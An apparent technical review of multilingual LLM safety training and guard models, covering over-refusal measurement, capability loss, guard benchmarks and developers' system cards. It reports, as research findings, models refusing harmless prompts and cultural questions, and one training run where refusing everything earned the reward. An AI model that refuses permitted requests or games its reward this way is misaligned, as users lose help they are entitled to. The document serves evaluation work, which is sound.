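Suppose 19% of the "harmless" test prompts really are harmful. A perfect model would refuse all of those and get an over-refusal rate of 19%. If $q$ is the share of wrong labels and $r$ is the measured rate, the true rate lies between:

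$$\frac{r - q}{1 - q} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{r}{1 - q}$$

For Olmo after SFT, the range is 11.6% to 35.1%. The rate before training was at most 3.3%, so it rose even if many of the labels are wrong. After DPO, the range is 1.0% to 24.4%, which means that anywhere from almost none to most of Olmo's remaining refusals could be correct.

The 19% is uncertain because each language had only one or two raters. Across harmful and harmless prompts, the English and German raters accepted 79 of 80 labels in each language, while the Croatian rater accepted 24 of 40. Some of that difference may come from how strict each rater was.

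OR-Bench, a widely used English set of prompts that sound toxic but are meant to be harmless, has a similar problem. The MSafeTemp researchers' judge model classified about 20% of its prompts as harmful, so the ideal score is about 20% rather than zero. Llama's score rose from 4.6% to 24.8% after SFT and DPO. The trained model may therefore be closer to the ideal than the original was, even though the increase looks like a serious loss of helpfulness.

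Results on the two tests can move in opposite directions. During SFT, Olmo's over-refusal on the multilingual harmless prompts rose tenfold while its OR-Bench score fell from 52.5% to 26.4%. DPO then reduced over-refusal on the multilingual prompts and raised the OR-Bench score to 49.8%. This is partly because OR-Bench is in English, and Olmo's behaviour on the English HarmBench templates hardly changed. The kind of prompt matters too, since the original Apertus 8B refused 82.6% of OR-Bench prompts but only 8.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which is also in English.

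Measured over-refusal also depends on what counts as a refusal. When a second judge counted only complete refusals by Apertus and Llama, most of the over-refusal after SFT disappeared, because the models had mainly given partial or hedged answers. This check didn't include Olmo, the model with the largest increase. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports refusals and disclaimers separately. The distinction matters to translators, who can delete a disclaimer and still use the translation. In the paper's translation tests, GPT-OSS mostly refused, Apertus and Gemma mostly added disclaimers, and Llama did both.

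Before comparing models, a team should have speakers of the language read the prompts labelled harmless that the trained model refused, along with a sample of those it answered. Reading only the refused prompts would show which refusals were justified, but not how many harmful prompts the test still contains.

### Lost knowledge and mathematics

The MSafeTemp models also lost some general ability. The table compares the instruction-tuned models before and after SFT and DPO. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems in English.

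| Model | MMLU, before | After | GSM8K, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6% | 61.7% | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 70.2% | 64.0% | 80.2% | 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.1% | 62.3% | 83.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 63.6% | 84.0% | 68.5% |

Llama lost more than 8 points on MMLU, though the researchers call the loss on that benchmark modest. Nearly all the decline happened during SFT, and DPO changed each score by less than two points.

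The researchers suggest that the larger loss in mathematics came from the quality of the general instruction data rather than from the safety examples, and one of their comparisons supports this. Starting from the pretrained version of Apertus 1.5, SFT on the full mix of general and safety data lowered the GSM8K score from 67.6% to 58.0%, while SFT on the safety data alone left it at 66.8%. But with the first Apertus model, SFT on the full mix and SFT on the safety data alone each lowered the score by about 5 points. Training a copy on only the general data would show how much each part contributes.

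These are English tests, so they can't show whether a model got worse at mathematics in Bengali. A team should run a multilingual test such as MGSM, along with some ordinary writing tasks in each language, before and after training.

### Limiting the damage by changing fewer weights

ACTR, the method that rewards agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer, trains only selected units in the attention modules. Zhang and colleagues compared this with training the same number of randomly chosen units. The attack success rate was almost the same either way, but the refusal rates on XSTest were very different.

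| Model and training | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 4.4% | 77.0% |
| Random units | 52.0% | 86.0% |
| Selected units | 6.4% | 89.5% |
| Gemma4-12B, before | 4.8% | 82.0% |
| Random units | 46.8% | 83.0% |
| Selected units | 4.8% | 89.0% |

Qwen3 refused 11 of XSTest's 250 safe requests before training, 16 after training the selected units, and 130 after training random ones. Its score for telling safe requests from unsafe ones, calculated with the separation formula, fell from 2.4 to 1.0 with random training and rose to 2.8 with ACTR.

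The training prompts were all harmful, which may explain the result with random units. If a model concludes that every request is dangerous and refuses them all, its answers always match its reasoning, so it always earns the reward. Training only the units that link the reasoning to the answer may make the model less likely to learn this shortcut.

None of the training prompts was in English, so over-refusal can spread from other languages into English. XSTest can't show whether ACTR raised over-refusal in the six training languages.

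ACTR didn't cause losses like those from MSafeTemp's SFT. Qwen3's average score over five languages rose from 84.96% to 89.20% on MGSM and stayed about level on MMMLU, the multilingual knowledge test. Gemma's MMMLU average rose from 42.33% to 48.97%, but the model may not have gained knowledge. Gemma's Thai score was 4.86% before training, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably gave many answers in a format the scoring didn't accept.

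### Knowledge that refusals hide

Over-refusal can also make a model look ignorant about a culture. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, call this the "alignment veto". They gave 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They then compared the models' answers with those of the people surveyed, using this score:

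$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\text{model's answer} - \text{average human answer}|}{\text{length of the scale}}$$

If people average 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the model answers 4, the score is $1 - 3/9 = 0.67$.

Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive topics, such as gay rights and domestic violence, and 12.4% of harmless ones. When a model refused, researchers looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers just before the refusal began. On sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers models gave openly.

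That difference is only about a quarter of a point on a 1-to-10 scale, and it rests on 29 questions. It didn't hold up on average across a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. Changing the models' internals gave better evidence that refusals block an answer. Strengthening or removing a refusal direction moved the refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, and with the direction removed, the models gave the answers that refusal had blocked.

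Refusals of sensitive questions also rose with each stage of training in a 32B Olmo model, from 9.3% after SFT to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it gave hardly changed over the last two stages. This was ordinary alignment training and wasn't meant to close a language gap, but a team that adds refusals in Arabic runs the same risk.

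The effect of language on refusals depended on how the researchers phrased the question. A model refused less often in the local language than in English when told to imagine being, say, Egyptian, but more often when asked how an average Egyptian would respond.

Asking in the local language lowered the accuracy score by 0.05 on average, which could reflect weaker language ability rather than weaker cultural knowledge. When asked in Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English.

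A test set of harmless questions should therefore include some about local opinions and customs. A model that refuses to describe what people in Algeria think about divorce prevents no harm, and its developers may wrongly conclude that it needs more data about Algeria.

### Answers in the wrong language

A model that refuses a harmful Slovak request in English avoids giving a harmful answer, but a user who doesn't read English can't understand why it refused or any advice it gave. The problem is worse for harmless requests, because a correct answer in English may be as useless to that user as a refusal. In RefusEU, an 8B Llama answered Slovak prompts in Slovak only 23% of the time after English-only training. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* concludes that smaller models may need both balanced multilingual data and selective translation.

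Teams should report language consistency separately for refusals and helpful answers. A model can learn a stock refusal in Slovak from a few hundred examples and still answer harmless Slovak questions in English, or it can refuse in English and answer in Slovak. A test with only harmful prompts mostly measures the language of the refusals.

### A release decision for three languages

Suppose a team has trained a model for Hindi, Swahili and Slovak. The team tested it on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in each language before and after training. Before looking at the results, the team set three limits for release: an ASR of at most 5%, over-refusal of at most 8%, and language consistency of at least 95% on the harmless prompts that the model answers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

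The last column is the share of harmless prompts that get a usable answer, meaning a helpful one in the right language. It equals $(1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \text{language consistency}$.

| Language | ASR | Over-refusal | Language consistency | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 12% → 4% | 5% → 6% | 98% → 97% | 93% → 91% |
| Swahili | 22% → 4% | 3% → 19% | 96% → 95% | 93% → 77% |
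| Slovak | 14% → 2% | 4% → 5% | 97% → 61% | 93% → 58% |

Slovak has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) but the worst result for users, which the averages would hide. In Slovak, ASR fell from 16% to 3.3%, but over-refusal rose from 4% to 10% and language consistency fell from 97% to 84%.

Most real requests are harmless, so small changes in over-refusal affect many people. If 1% of requests are harmful, then for every 10,000 requests in Swahili, training prevents 18 harmful answers but also eliminates about 1,600 usable ones. In Hindi, it prevents 8 harmful answers and eliminates about 190 usable ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. The loss in Swahili could be justified if the 18 harmful answers were working instructions for a weapon, but not if they were rude jokes.

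Hindi passes all three limits. The one-point rise in over-refusal is four prompts out of 400, which could easily be chance.

The model fails on language consistency in Slovak. The team should add harmless Slovak prompts with Slovak answers and train again. It can't rely on the 2% attack success rate yet, because the rate may rise once the model answers in Slovak.

In Swahili, the problem is over-refusal, so the team first checks the labels. Swahili speakers read all 400 prompts labeled harmless and decide that 30 are harmful, all of them among the 76 that the model refused. That leaves 46 mistaken refusals out of 370 prompts, or 12.4%, which is still above the limit. The team then runs a round of DPO on the model's own Swahili answers, mostly to harmless prompts, and repeats the full test.

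Keeping the old model in the meantime is also unsafe, since it answers 22% of harmful Swahili prompts. If the team can route requests by language, it could release the new model in Hindi now and keep the old one for Slovak and Swahili, with a separate filter for the most dangerous topics. If one model has to serve all three languages, the team should wait for the next round of training, because the new model would leave about four in ten harmless Slovak requests without a usable answer.

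## Adding a multilingual guard model

A team that must keep an unsafe model in service during retraining can add a guard model. An input guard classifies the user's prompt before the main model answers. An output guard classifies the answer, either before the user sees it or while the main model is still writing it. The guard only supplies a label or a probability, and the developer decides how to use it, such as by showing a fixed refusal or sending the case to a stronger model for a second check.

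An input guard saves compute because the main model doesn't have to answer blocked prompts, but it also blocks prompts that the main model would have handled safely. An output guard can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, but the user has to wait for the check. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) shortens the wait by scoring each token as the main model writes it. This works out at 0.37 milliseconds per token on one H100 graphics processor when the guard checks 64 answers at once. The user still sees any harmful text that appears before the guard reacts, unless the developer holds back a short buffer of text.

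Extending the guard to a new language is often quicker than retraining the main model. The first training stage of HaloGuard 2.0's multilingual version took 6.9 hours on two H100s. Extending the guard also can't make the main model worse at mathematics or cause it to answer Slovak prompts in English. One guard can serve several models, including closed ones, and the developer can switch it on for one language at a time.

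### Translated training data at scale

Researchers usually score guards with F1. If a guard catches $c$ harmful items, misses $m$ and wrongly flags $f$ harmless ones, then:

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2c}{2c + m + f}$$

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained guards with 0.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million of these are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English set of labelled prompts and answers, and each translation keeps the label of its English original. The other 0.43 million come from real conversations with chatbots. On PolyGuardPrompts, a test set of about 1,700 conversations translated into all 17 languages, the 7B guard scored 87.1 for harmful prompts and 74.1 for harmful answers.

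The real conversations made the guard more reliable on unfamiliar data. With translated data alone, the 7B guard scored 85.0 on PolyGuardPrompts and caught 79.8% of the unsafe text in eight other datasets. With real conversations alone, it scored only 64.7 but caught 82.3%. With the full mix, it scored 83.8 and caught 81.3%.

Translation quality mattered less than one might expect, since removing poor translations made the 7B guard worse on most tests and the 8B guard better. Raters also disagreed about what was harmful, even in the English originals. Their agreement averaged 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so no guard can match every rater. PolyGuard includes no low-resource languages because its developers lacked models good enough to extend their method to those languages.

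### Cultural adaptation

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, tried to make translated data less American. Their 8B guard learned from a dataset of 386,661 examples in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese. The method has four stages:

1. A language model separates English examples that are tied to a particular culture from general ones.
2. Another model rewrites the culture-specific examples for each target culture, still in English, by changing details such as names, places and festivals. Four models then label the result.
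3. Google Translate translates the examples.
4. The pipeline translates them back into English and drops any whose safety label has changed. A further check removes poor translations.

A guard model trained on plain translations averaged 81.7 on eight multilingual tests, and one trained on adapted data averaged 82.8. Adding jailbreak examples and more quality filtering raised the average to 84.2, compared with 83.1 for PolyGuard. Most of the improvement from adaptation came from two tests made of translated English prompts. On the Aya prompts, which native speakers wrote, adaptation added only 1.1 points.

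The gain may be modest because the second stage keeps an adapted example only if its new label matches the original one. This discards cases in which moving a request to another culture changes whether it is harmful. A guard trained this way can learn that a local name may appear in a hateful joke, but it learns little about harms that exist in only one culture. Lemofouet and colleagues write in their review that native speakers validated the data, but the pipeline has no such stage.

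Average F1 on harmful prompts in 17 languages rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, but only to 85.3 with twelve. Some of the increase from two to four languages may come from additional examples. The 17 test languages include those used in training.

### Broad coverage and regional guards

Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its developers say it supports 119 languages, but its training data is concentrated in far fewer. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Chinese and English make up 48.5% of the 1.19 million training examples, 11 other named languages make up most of the rest, and all remaining languages share 5.6%. For most of the 119 languages, the guard therefore relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned in pretraining.

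Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label, which a developer can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Switching from strict to loose mode lowers the 8B guard's score more in some languages than in others. On toxic prompts from the RTP-LX test, the score falls from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, and from 83.9 to 43.9 on average over 30 less prominent languages. A developer who picks loose mode after looking only at English results could lose much more protection than expected in other languages.

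Regional guards cover fewer languages and aim to cover them better. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, which Shan and colleagues (2025) built for Southeast Asia from 266,000 prompts, some local and some translated, in nine languages. They report a 48% improvement over LlamaGuard, Meta's guard, in the rate of successful defence, but that single figure doesn't show how the nine languages compare. LionGuard 2, a guard for Singapore, includes local categories of harm and text in Singlish. Its developers found that adding naively translated data made it worse, so the mixed effect of bad translations in PolyGuard may not extend to slang and mixed languages.

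### Guards that reason from little data

A guard can also write out its reasoning before giving a label. In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a guard called ConsistentGuard on only 1,000 examples. Training starts with SFT, continues with reinforcement learning that encourages longer and more varied reasoning, and ends with a stage that aligns the reasoning across languages. Lemofouet and colleagues report in their review that the guard beats larger classifiers, which would make the approach attractive for languages with almost no safety data.

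Reasoning alone doesn't reliably help, though. Joshi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning switched on and off, using their own test set in nine languages. Reasoning made every model better at classifying prompts and worse at classifying answers. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 77.2 to 79.6 on prompts and fell from 81.8 to 75.7 on answers. These models weren't trained to reason consistently across languages, so the result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, but it suggests testing a reasoning guard separately on prompts and answers. Generating the reasoning also adds delay, which matters most for an output guard.

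### HaloGuard 2.0 and its rivals

The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 scored highest at detecting harmful answers in Lenin and colleagues' comparison, despite its size of only 0.8 billion parameters. It was trained on 1.06 million PolyGuard examples and scored 83.1 on PolyGuardPrompts, compared with 78.1 for the 4B Qwen3Guard. Two other recent guards, the 20B GPT-OSS-Safeguard and the 3B Shieldstral, scored 80.0 and 78.3 under slightly different test conditions.

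The table shows F1 for harmful answers by language, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The last HaloGuard figure is an average of its published scores for the eight languages.

| Language | LlamaGuard 3 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 4B | HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.7 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 87.1 |
| Spanish | 67.2 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 88.4 |
| Chinese | 62.8 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 83.5 |
| Arabic | 62.6 | 77.2 | 78.6 | 82.7 |
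| Korean | 64.0 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 82.5 |
| Eight others, including Hindi and Thai | 65.4 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 81.1 |

HaloGuard 2.0 is weak in two of the eight other languages, scoring 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi, but the average across the eight does not show this. In Hindi, it misses 22.2% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 12.8% of safe ones, compared with 4.6% and 4.7% in English. The small underlying model may know less Hindi. Poor translation is not an obvious explanation, because people rated PolyGuard's Hindi translations higher than those in any other language.

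HaloGuard's lead is also less certain than its score suggests. After training on PolyGuard's data alone, the guard scored 64.9, below PolyGuard itself. It gained the other 18.2 points in a second stage, when the developers trained it on new examples generated from its failures on PolyGuardPrompts. Even if they copied no test items, they trained the guard to correct the kinds of mistakes it made on this test. A fair comparison with Qwen3Guard needs a test that neither developer used.

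After its first training stage, the English version mostly judged the prompt and ignored the answer, another problem that could affect any output guard. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs of answers, each with one safe and one harmful answer to the same prompt. It got both answers right in only 13.9% of pairs and flagged both or neither in the rest. Judging by the prompt had worked in training because nearly all the harmful answers there were harmful from the first word.

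The second stage reduced the problem in English by adding matched pairs and marking where the harm begins. The training data in other languages has no such marks. A team can check for the shortcut by writing a few dozen matched pairs in Hindi or Thai, including some refusals of harmful requests. A guard that flags these refusals would block the answers that safety training aims to produce.

### African languages

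UbuntuGuard tests whether a guard can detect when an assistant has broken a written policy. The table shows F1 scores from Abdullahi and colleagues' tests in English and ten African languages. The first three models are multilingual guards with fixed categories of harm. The GPT-OSS-Safeguard models accept a policy that the developer writes, and the last two are general-purpose models.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
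|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Two language models generated one compliant and one violating conversation for each query, so about half of the conversations break the policy. A guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67. None of the three multilingual guards scored higher than that when both texts were in an African language. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard scored below 67 even in English, so part of their problem is that they weren't built to apply written policies. CultureGuard's drop of almost 20 points is better evidence of a language gap.

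Eleven of the 15 models in the study did better with the policy in English than with a translated one, even though the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring translations beforehand. Keeping the policy in English is also less work. Misclassification rates with English policies varied widely by language, averaging 19% for Swahili conversations and 41% for Ewe ones.

Model size helped less than the English scores suggest. When everything was in an African language, the 120B safeguard model scored 26 points lower than the 20B version. Size and English scores are therefore not reliable ways to choose a guard for Hausa or Ewe users.

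### Translating first and classifying in English

A developer can also translate each message into English and use an English guard. English guards have better training data, and adding a language requires only a translator. According to Lemofouet and colleagues' review, this approach always beats multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages.

The study behind that summary, *Translate, then Detect*, supports a more cautious conclusion. It compared the two approaches on human-written comments in 17 languages. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when the competing classifier had no training on the same kind of text, but in only 3 of 7 when it had. The comparison also favoured translation somewhat, because the researchers picked the best combination of translator and English classifier for each language.

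Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translation quality, so it helped least where a team is least likely to have a good multilingual classifier. The study did find that translation had an advantage in 6 of 7 low-resource languages, which may be the source of the review's claim, but that comparison was with Llama 3.1 8B acting as a judge.

None of this directly tests guards for chatbots. The classifiers were older, smaller models that detect toxic comments, and a harmful request, such as one for help with fraud, may be polite. A team can find out which approach works better for its own languages by running a multilingual guard on the original prompts from its baseline test and an English guard on English translations of them.

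Translation is likely to fail in several situations:

- **The text is in dialect or mixes languages.** *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns of translation errors here and in languages with complex word forms. Native guards struggle too: PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94.1 on English attack prompts to 88.6 on versions that switched between languages.
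- **The translator refuses.** A pipeline should treat a refusal as a reason for another check, never as a safe label.
- **The harm depends on the original words.** The Persian "little monkey" insult is an example.
- **Answers have to appear immediately.** An output guard that needs a translation can't check each token as it arrives, because the translator needs whole phrases.

In *Translate, then Detect*, fine-tuning the translating model to refuse less often improved detection in 11 of 17 languages, most of them high-resource. However, it could reduce accuracy in low-resource languages.

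### How much harm gets past the guard

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful prompts in both English and language X. A guard catches 90% of harmful cases in English and 60% in X. If the guard's errors are independent of the model's, the share that gets past both is:

$$\text{English: } 5\% \times (1 - 0.90) = 0.5\% \qquad\qquad \text{X: } 5\% \times (1 - 0.60) = 2\%$$

The guard reduces harm in both languages, but it creates a gap between them that the main model didn't have. Speakers of X are now four times as likely as English speakers to get a harmful answer to a harmful prompt.

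The two systems' errors may not be independent, because the same prompts can get past both. The next table uses invented numbers for language X, where 10% of harmful prompts use slang that both systems handle poorly.

| Harmful prompts in X | Share of prompts | Model is unsafe | Guard catches | Past both, as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 90% | 1% | 65% | 0.3% |
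| Slang | 10% | 41% | 15% | 3.5% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 60% | 3.8% |

The overall rates are still 5% and 60%, but 3.8% of harmful prompts now get past both systems, almost twice the earlier estimate. This overlap is more likely if the guard and the main model started from the same pretrained model or learned from the same translated data. Overlap can also help the team, because a prompt that is too garbled for the guard may also confuse the main model and keep it from giving a harmful answer.

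The team should therefore run the guard on the main model's own unsafe answers. A baseline test with 400 harmful prompts and a 5% unsafe rate provides only 20 such answers. If the guard catches 12, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A useful estimate requires more prompts or several answers to each prompt.

### False alarms when harmful prompts are rare

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and an input guard wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful, and the guard flags 2,997 of the 99,900 harmless ones. If it catches every harmful prompt, there are about 30 false alarms for each harmful prompt caught. That rises to about 33 if it catches 90% of them and about 50 if it catches 60%.

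F1 on a test set hides this problem because test sets contain far more harmful material than real traffic. In PolyGuardPrompts, about one in six answers is harmful, and 75.5% of the answers that HaloGuard 2.0 flags are harmful. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the guard would wrongly flag about 49 safe answers in English, and about 164 in Hindi, for each harmful one it caught. Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, since many safe answers in the test respond to prompts that sound harmful.

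To the user, a false alarm that blocks an answer is the same as over-refusal. A developer can reduce these false alarms by using the guard to select prompts for a slower check instead of blocking them. Suppose a stronger model clears 95% of the harmless prompts that the guard flags and confirms 90% of the harmful ones. In the English example, false alarms would fall from 2,997 to about 150 and harmful prompts caught from 90 to 81, or fewer than two false alarms for each harmful prompt caught. The stronger model would have to check only about 3% of the traffic, but it has to work in the user's language too.

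The guard model's thresholds should differ by language if its error rates do. A single threshold may produce too many false alarms in Hindi and still miss more harmful content there than in English.

### What a guard can't repair

A guard model can block the main model's answers but can't improve them. If the main model refuses harmless Swahili questions or answers them in broken Swahili, adding a guard won't fix either problem and can only increase the number of blocked requests. A user who asks about self-harm needs a helpful reply in a language they understand, which a fixed refusal doesn't provide.

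A guard also catches only the kinds of harm its developers defined. HaloGuard 2.0 counts a rude answer as safe if it gives no harmful help, so many insults are outside its scope. If speakers of a language consider certain insults serious, the team needs a different guard or additional training data. Anyone who downloads an open model can also run it without the guard, so the model itself still needs safety training.

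### Judging a model with its own guard

Guards often help to make training data, for example by removing answers they classify as unsafe. Using the same guard to evaluate the trained model is misleading, because the kinds of harm it misses stay in the training data and are missed again in the test. Suppose 8% of the Hindi answers in a training set are harmful and the guard detects only a quarter of them. Filtering removes 2% of the answers and leaves the other 6% that are harmful. If the trained model copies those, the guard will measure an ASR near zero.

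Training directly on a guard's judgement makes over-refusal worse. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen3-4B whenever Qwen3Guard classified both its reasoning and its answer as safe. After training, the model refused 96.6% of test requests when answering without written reasoning, up from 12.9%. A revised reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals lowered the rate to 5.3%.

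The developers also tested the result with other judges. WildGuard, another guard model, classed 98.1% of the revised model's answers as safe, but a large general-purpose Qwen model classed only 86.5% as safe. Both judges found a large improvement over the original model, so it is clearer that safety improved than by how much.

Guards with different names can share blind spots if their training data overlaps. PolyGuard's training data comes largely from WildGuardMix, and the multilingual HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on PolyGuard's data. PolyGuard was also one of the four models that labelled CultureGuard's adapted examples. A team should trace where each guard's labels came from, choose a judge that had no part in making the guard's training data, and have speakers of each language grade a sample of the answers the judge labelled safe.

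## What model developers report about their own multilingual safety work

A team that builds on someone else's model inherits that developer's safety training. For a closed model, the main source of information about that training is the developer's own publications, usually a system card or model card that outlines the model and gives safety results. Few of the reports Yong and colleagues surveyed described any multilingual safety training.

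### Meta's Llama 3 report

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives one of the fuller accounts of a developer's multilingual safety work. The models it covers officially support English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Meta's researchers found that safety knowledge in English did not readily transfer to other languages, so they collected safety data for each language. Some languages benefited from transfer and others needed more data of their own, which is consistent with the mixed results of later experiments.

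Meta's researchers tracked the violation rate, which is close to what other papers call the attack success rate (ASR), and the false refusal rate, which measures over-refusal. They added harmful prompts and borderline harmless ones in rounds, checking both rates as they went. Meta said it aimed to keep both low, and it described some competitors as prioritizing one over the other.

Without Meta's guard model, the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, had a much lower violation rate than a competing open model but refused more harmless prompts, so it didn't entirely avoid the trade-off. Meta didn't name the competitor, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

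Collecting data for each language also didn't close the gap in the smallest model of the family. In the 2026 test described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B was less safe in Hindi than in English, although Hindi is one of its eight supported languages.

### Anthropic's Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists the languages in its main safety test: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The test has harmful and harmless prompts in 16 policy areas. None of the seven languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds that Deng and colleagues used.

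Anthropic reports how often its models gave harmless answers to harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless prompts. It tested the models through its API with no system prompt, and on its chat service, claude.ai, with a system prompt that includes safety instructions.

| Model | Harmless answers to harmful prompts, API | Same, claude.ai | Harmless prompts refused, API | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
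| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Anthropic reports every figure for all seven languages combined, but it does break the results down by subject. Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the request and then give related practical details. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, so the 5.33% failure rate isn't comparable to an attack success rate on MultiJail.

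The system prompt removed about nine in ten of Fable 5.1's failures but led to a few more refusals. This matters to teams using the API, who have to write their own instructions. Anthropic pooled its figures across languages, so readers can't tell whether such instructions help as much in Hindi as in English.

Every model refuses fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts on the API. These over-refusal results are good but may be of little use for comparing languages, because the prompts, unlike those in MORBench, may be too easy to show which languages a model handles worse.

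Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which a simulated user pushed the model towards harm, and the results were much worse. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases on the API (with a margin of 14 points) and 94% on claude.ai. For single prompts on the same subject, 99.30% of answers on the API were harmless. Anthropic states that the single prompts covered all the tested languages but doesn't state which languages the conversations were in, so the 60% may not apply to Korean or Arabic.

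Anthropic describes Claude's training in general terms. The data includes public web text, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Anthropic then trains Claude towards the values in its constitution, a public statement of how Claude should behave. It also pays crowd workers to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack the models. The description doesn't specify which languages these workers used or how much safety data there was in each language. It mentions only that Claude usually answers in the user's language and that quality varies between languages.

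Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports few needless refusals and a slightly lower rate of harmless answers than Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those two models in November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the new models' system card and earlier summaries.

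### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published a summary for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, under the European Union's AI Act. The summary describes the languages in the training data in one sentence, which says the data is multilingual, with "strong English coverage" and substantial representation of the EU's official languages and others from around the world. That sentence covers the training data as a whole, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had any safety examples in Latvian, for example.

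In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The requests came from real use and from people trying to break the model. OpenAI doesn't mention language in stating this result. The tests may well have included many languages, since people use OpenAI's models all over the world, but the statement isn't evidence of improvement in any particular language.

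Google reports multilingual safety on a separate line in its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a predecessor of Gemini 4. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes an automatic test of Google's safety policies "across multiple languages" and reports a change of less than 0.2 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro. Such a small change suggests that the new model is about as safe as the old one on average. A new customer can't judge from the change how safe either model is, because both could fail on 1% of prompts or on 10%. Google also reports that unjustified refusals stayed low.

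Google Cloud also reports in its documentation for Gemini products that most of the benchmarks it used, including all of its fairness evaluations, are in American English, and it warns that performance may be worse in other languages. The fairness scores for these products therefore do not measure, for instance, how the model treats the Badjao when someone asks about them in Filipino.

### Open models

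When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can test it without limits, which can make up for a lack of detail in the developer's own report. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card for one of its open models, lists support for over 140 languages. El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) describe the model family in *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. Support means that a model can read and write a language to some standard, but it may not refuse harmful requests reliably in that language. In the ACTR experiments, for example, Gemma4-12B was less safe in Bengali than in English.

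The developers of Apertus, the Swiss model used in several of the experiments above, went further by releasing their training data, recipes and code along with the weights. *Apertus* (2025) calls such models fully open, to distinguish them from models that are only open-weight. Outsiders can therefore check how much Amharic safety data the model learned from. Its developers evaluated it in over 94 languages, with particular attention to African and Eurasian ones. That total covers every kind of evaluation, from pretraining onwards, so it doesn't show that safety was tested in all of them.

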